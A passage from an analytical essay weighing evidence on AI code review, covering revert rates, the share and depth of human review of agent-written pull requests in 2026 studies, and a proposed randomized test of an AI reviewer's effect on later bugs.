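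He and colleagues reasonably take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality. But it doesn't show that the AI reviewer caught the bugs that people would have caught, because human reviewers may never have caught many bugs of the kind that lead to a revert. Bug-fix pull requests per developer also rose to an estimated 2.6 times their earlier level, compared with 1.8 times for all pull requests, and the data can't show whether they fixed old bugs or new ones. Reverts also don't capture unnoticed security holes or code that will be hard to change later. Even if the revert rate stays constant, the number of reverts triples when volume triples.

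The study also lacks a comparison that would isolate the critic's effect. It was designed to estimate how AI coding tools affected output by comparing developers before and after they started using them. AI review was not randomly assigned, and it spread through the company while developers were adopting new tools and writing more code with AI.

Human review became less common at He and colleagues' company, but more common for agent-written code in a sample of public GitHub projects. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) found that the share of merged agent-written pull requests in those projects with no human review fell from over 50% in mid-2025 towards about 14% in early 2026, the usual rate for human-written ones. But in 40.1% of agent-written pull requests, the only person who examined the code was the developer who had started the agent,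 compared with 21.5% for human-written ones. Whether agents' code gets more or less independent review than people's depends on whether that developer counts as a reviewer or as the author.

*On Autopilot?* (2026) reports that most open-source pull requests written by a person with AI were closed without any explicit review. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers 224 organizations, mostly AI developers. Throughout the period, humans reviewed about 80% of these organizations' pull requests without detectable AI use, and the rate for those with AI use was typically about 8 percentage points lower. Counting reviewed pull requests would miss most of the decline in review, because its depth changed more than its frequency. By June 2026, human reviewers' comments per thousand lines had fallen to 36% of their early-2024 level on pull requests with AI use,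 and to 46% on the others.

None of these figures links a review to later bugs in the same code. A company with an AI reviewer could test for a link by hiding the reviewer's comments on a random half of its pull requests and comparing the share of changes in each half that later needed a revert or a fix. If the reviewer cut that share from 2% to 1.5%, about 11,000 pull requests in each half would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The company that He and colleagues examined produced that many in a little over three months, at its average volume over the study.
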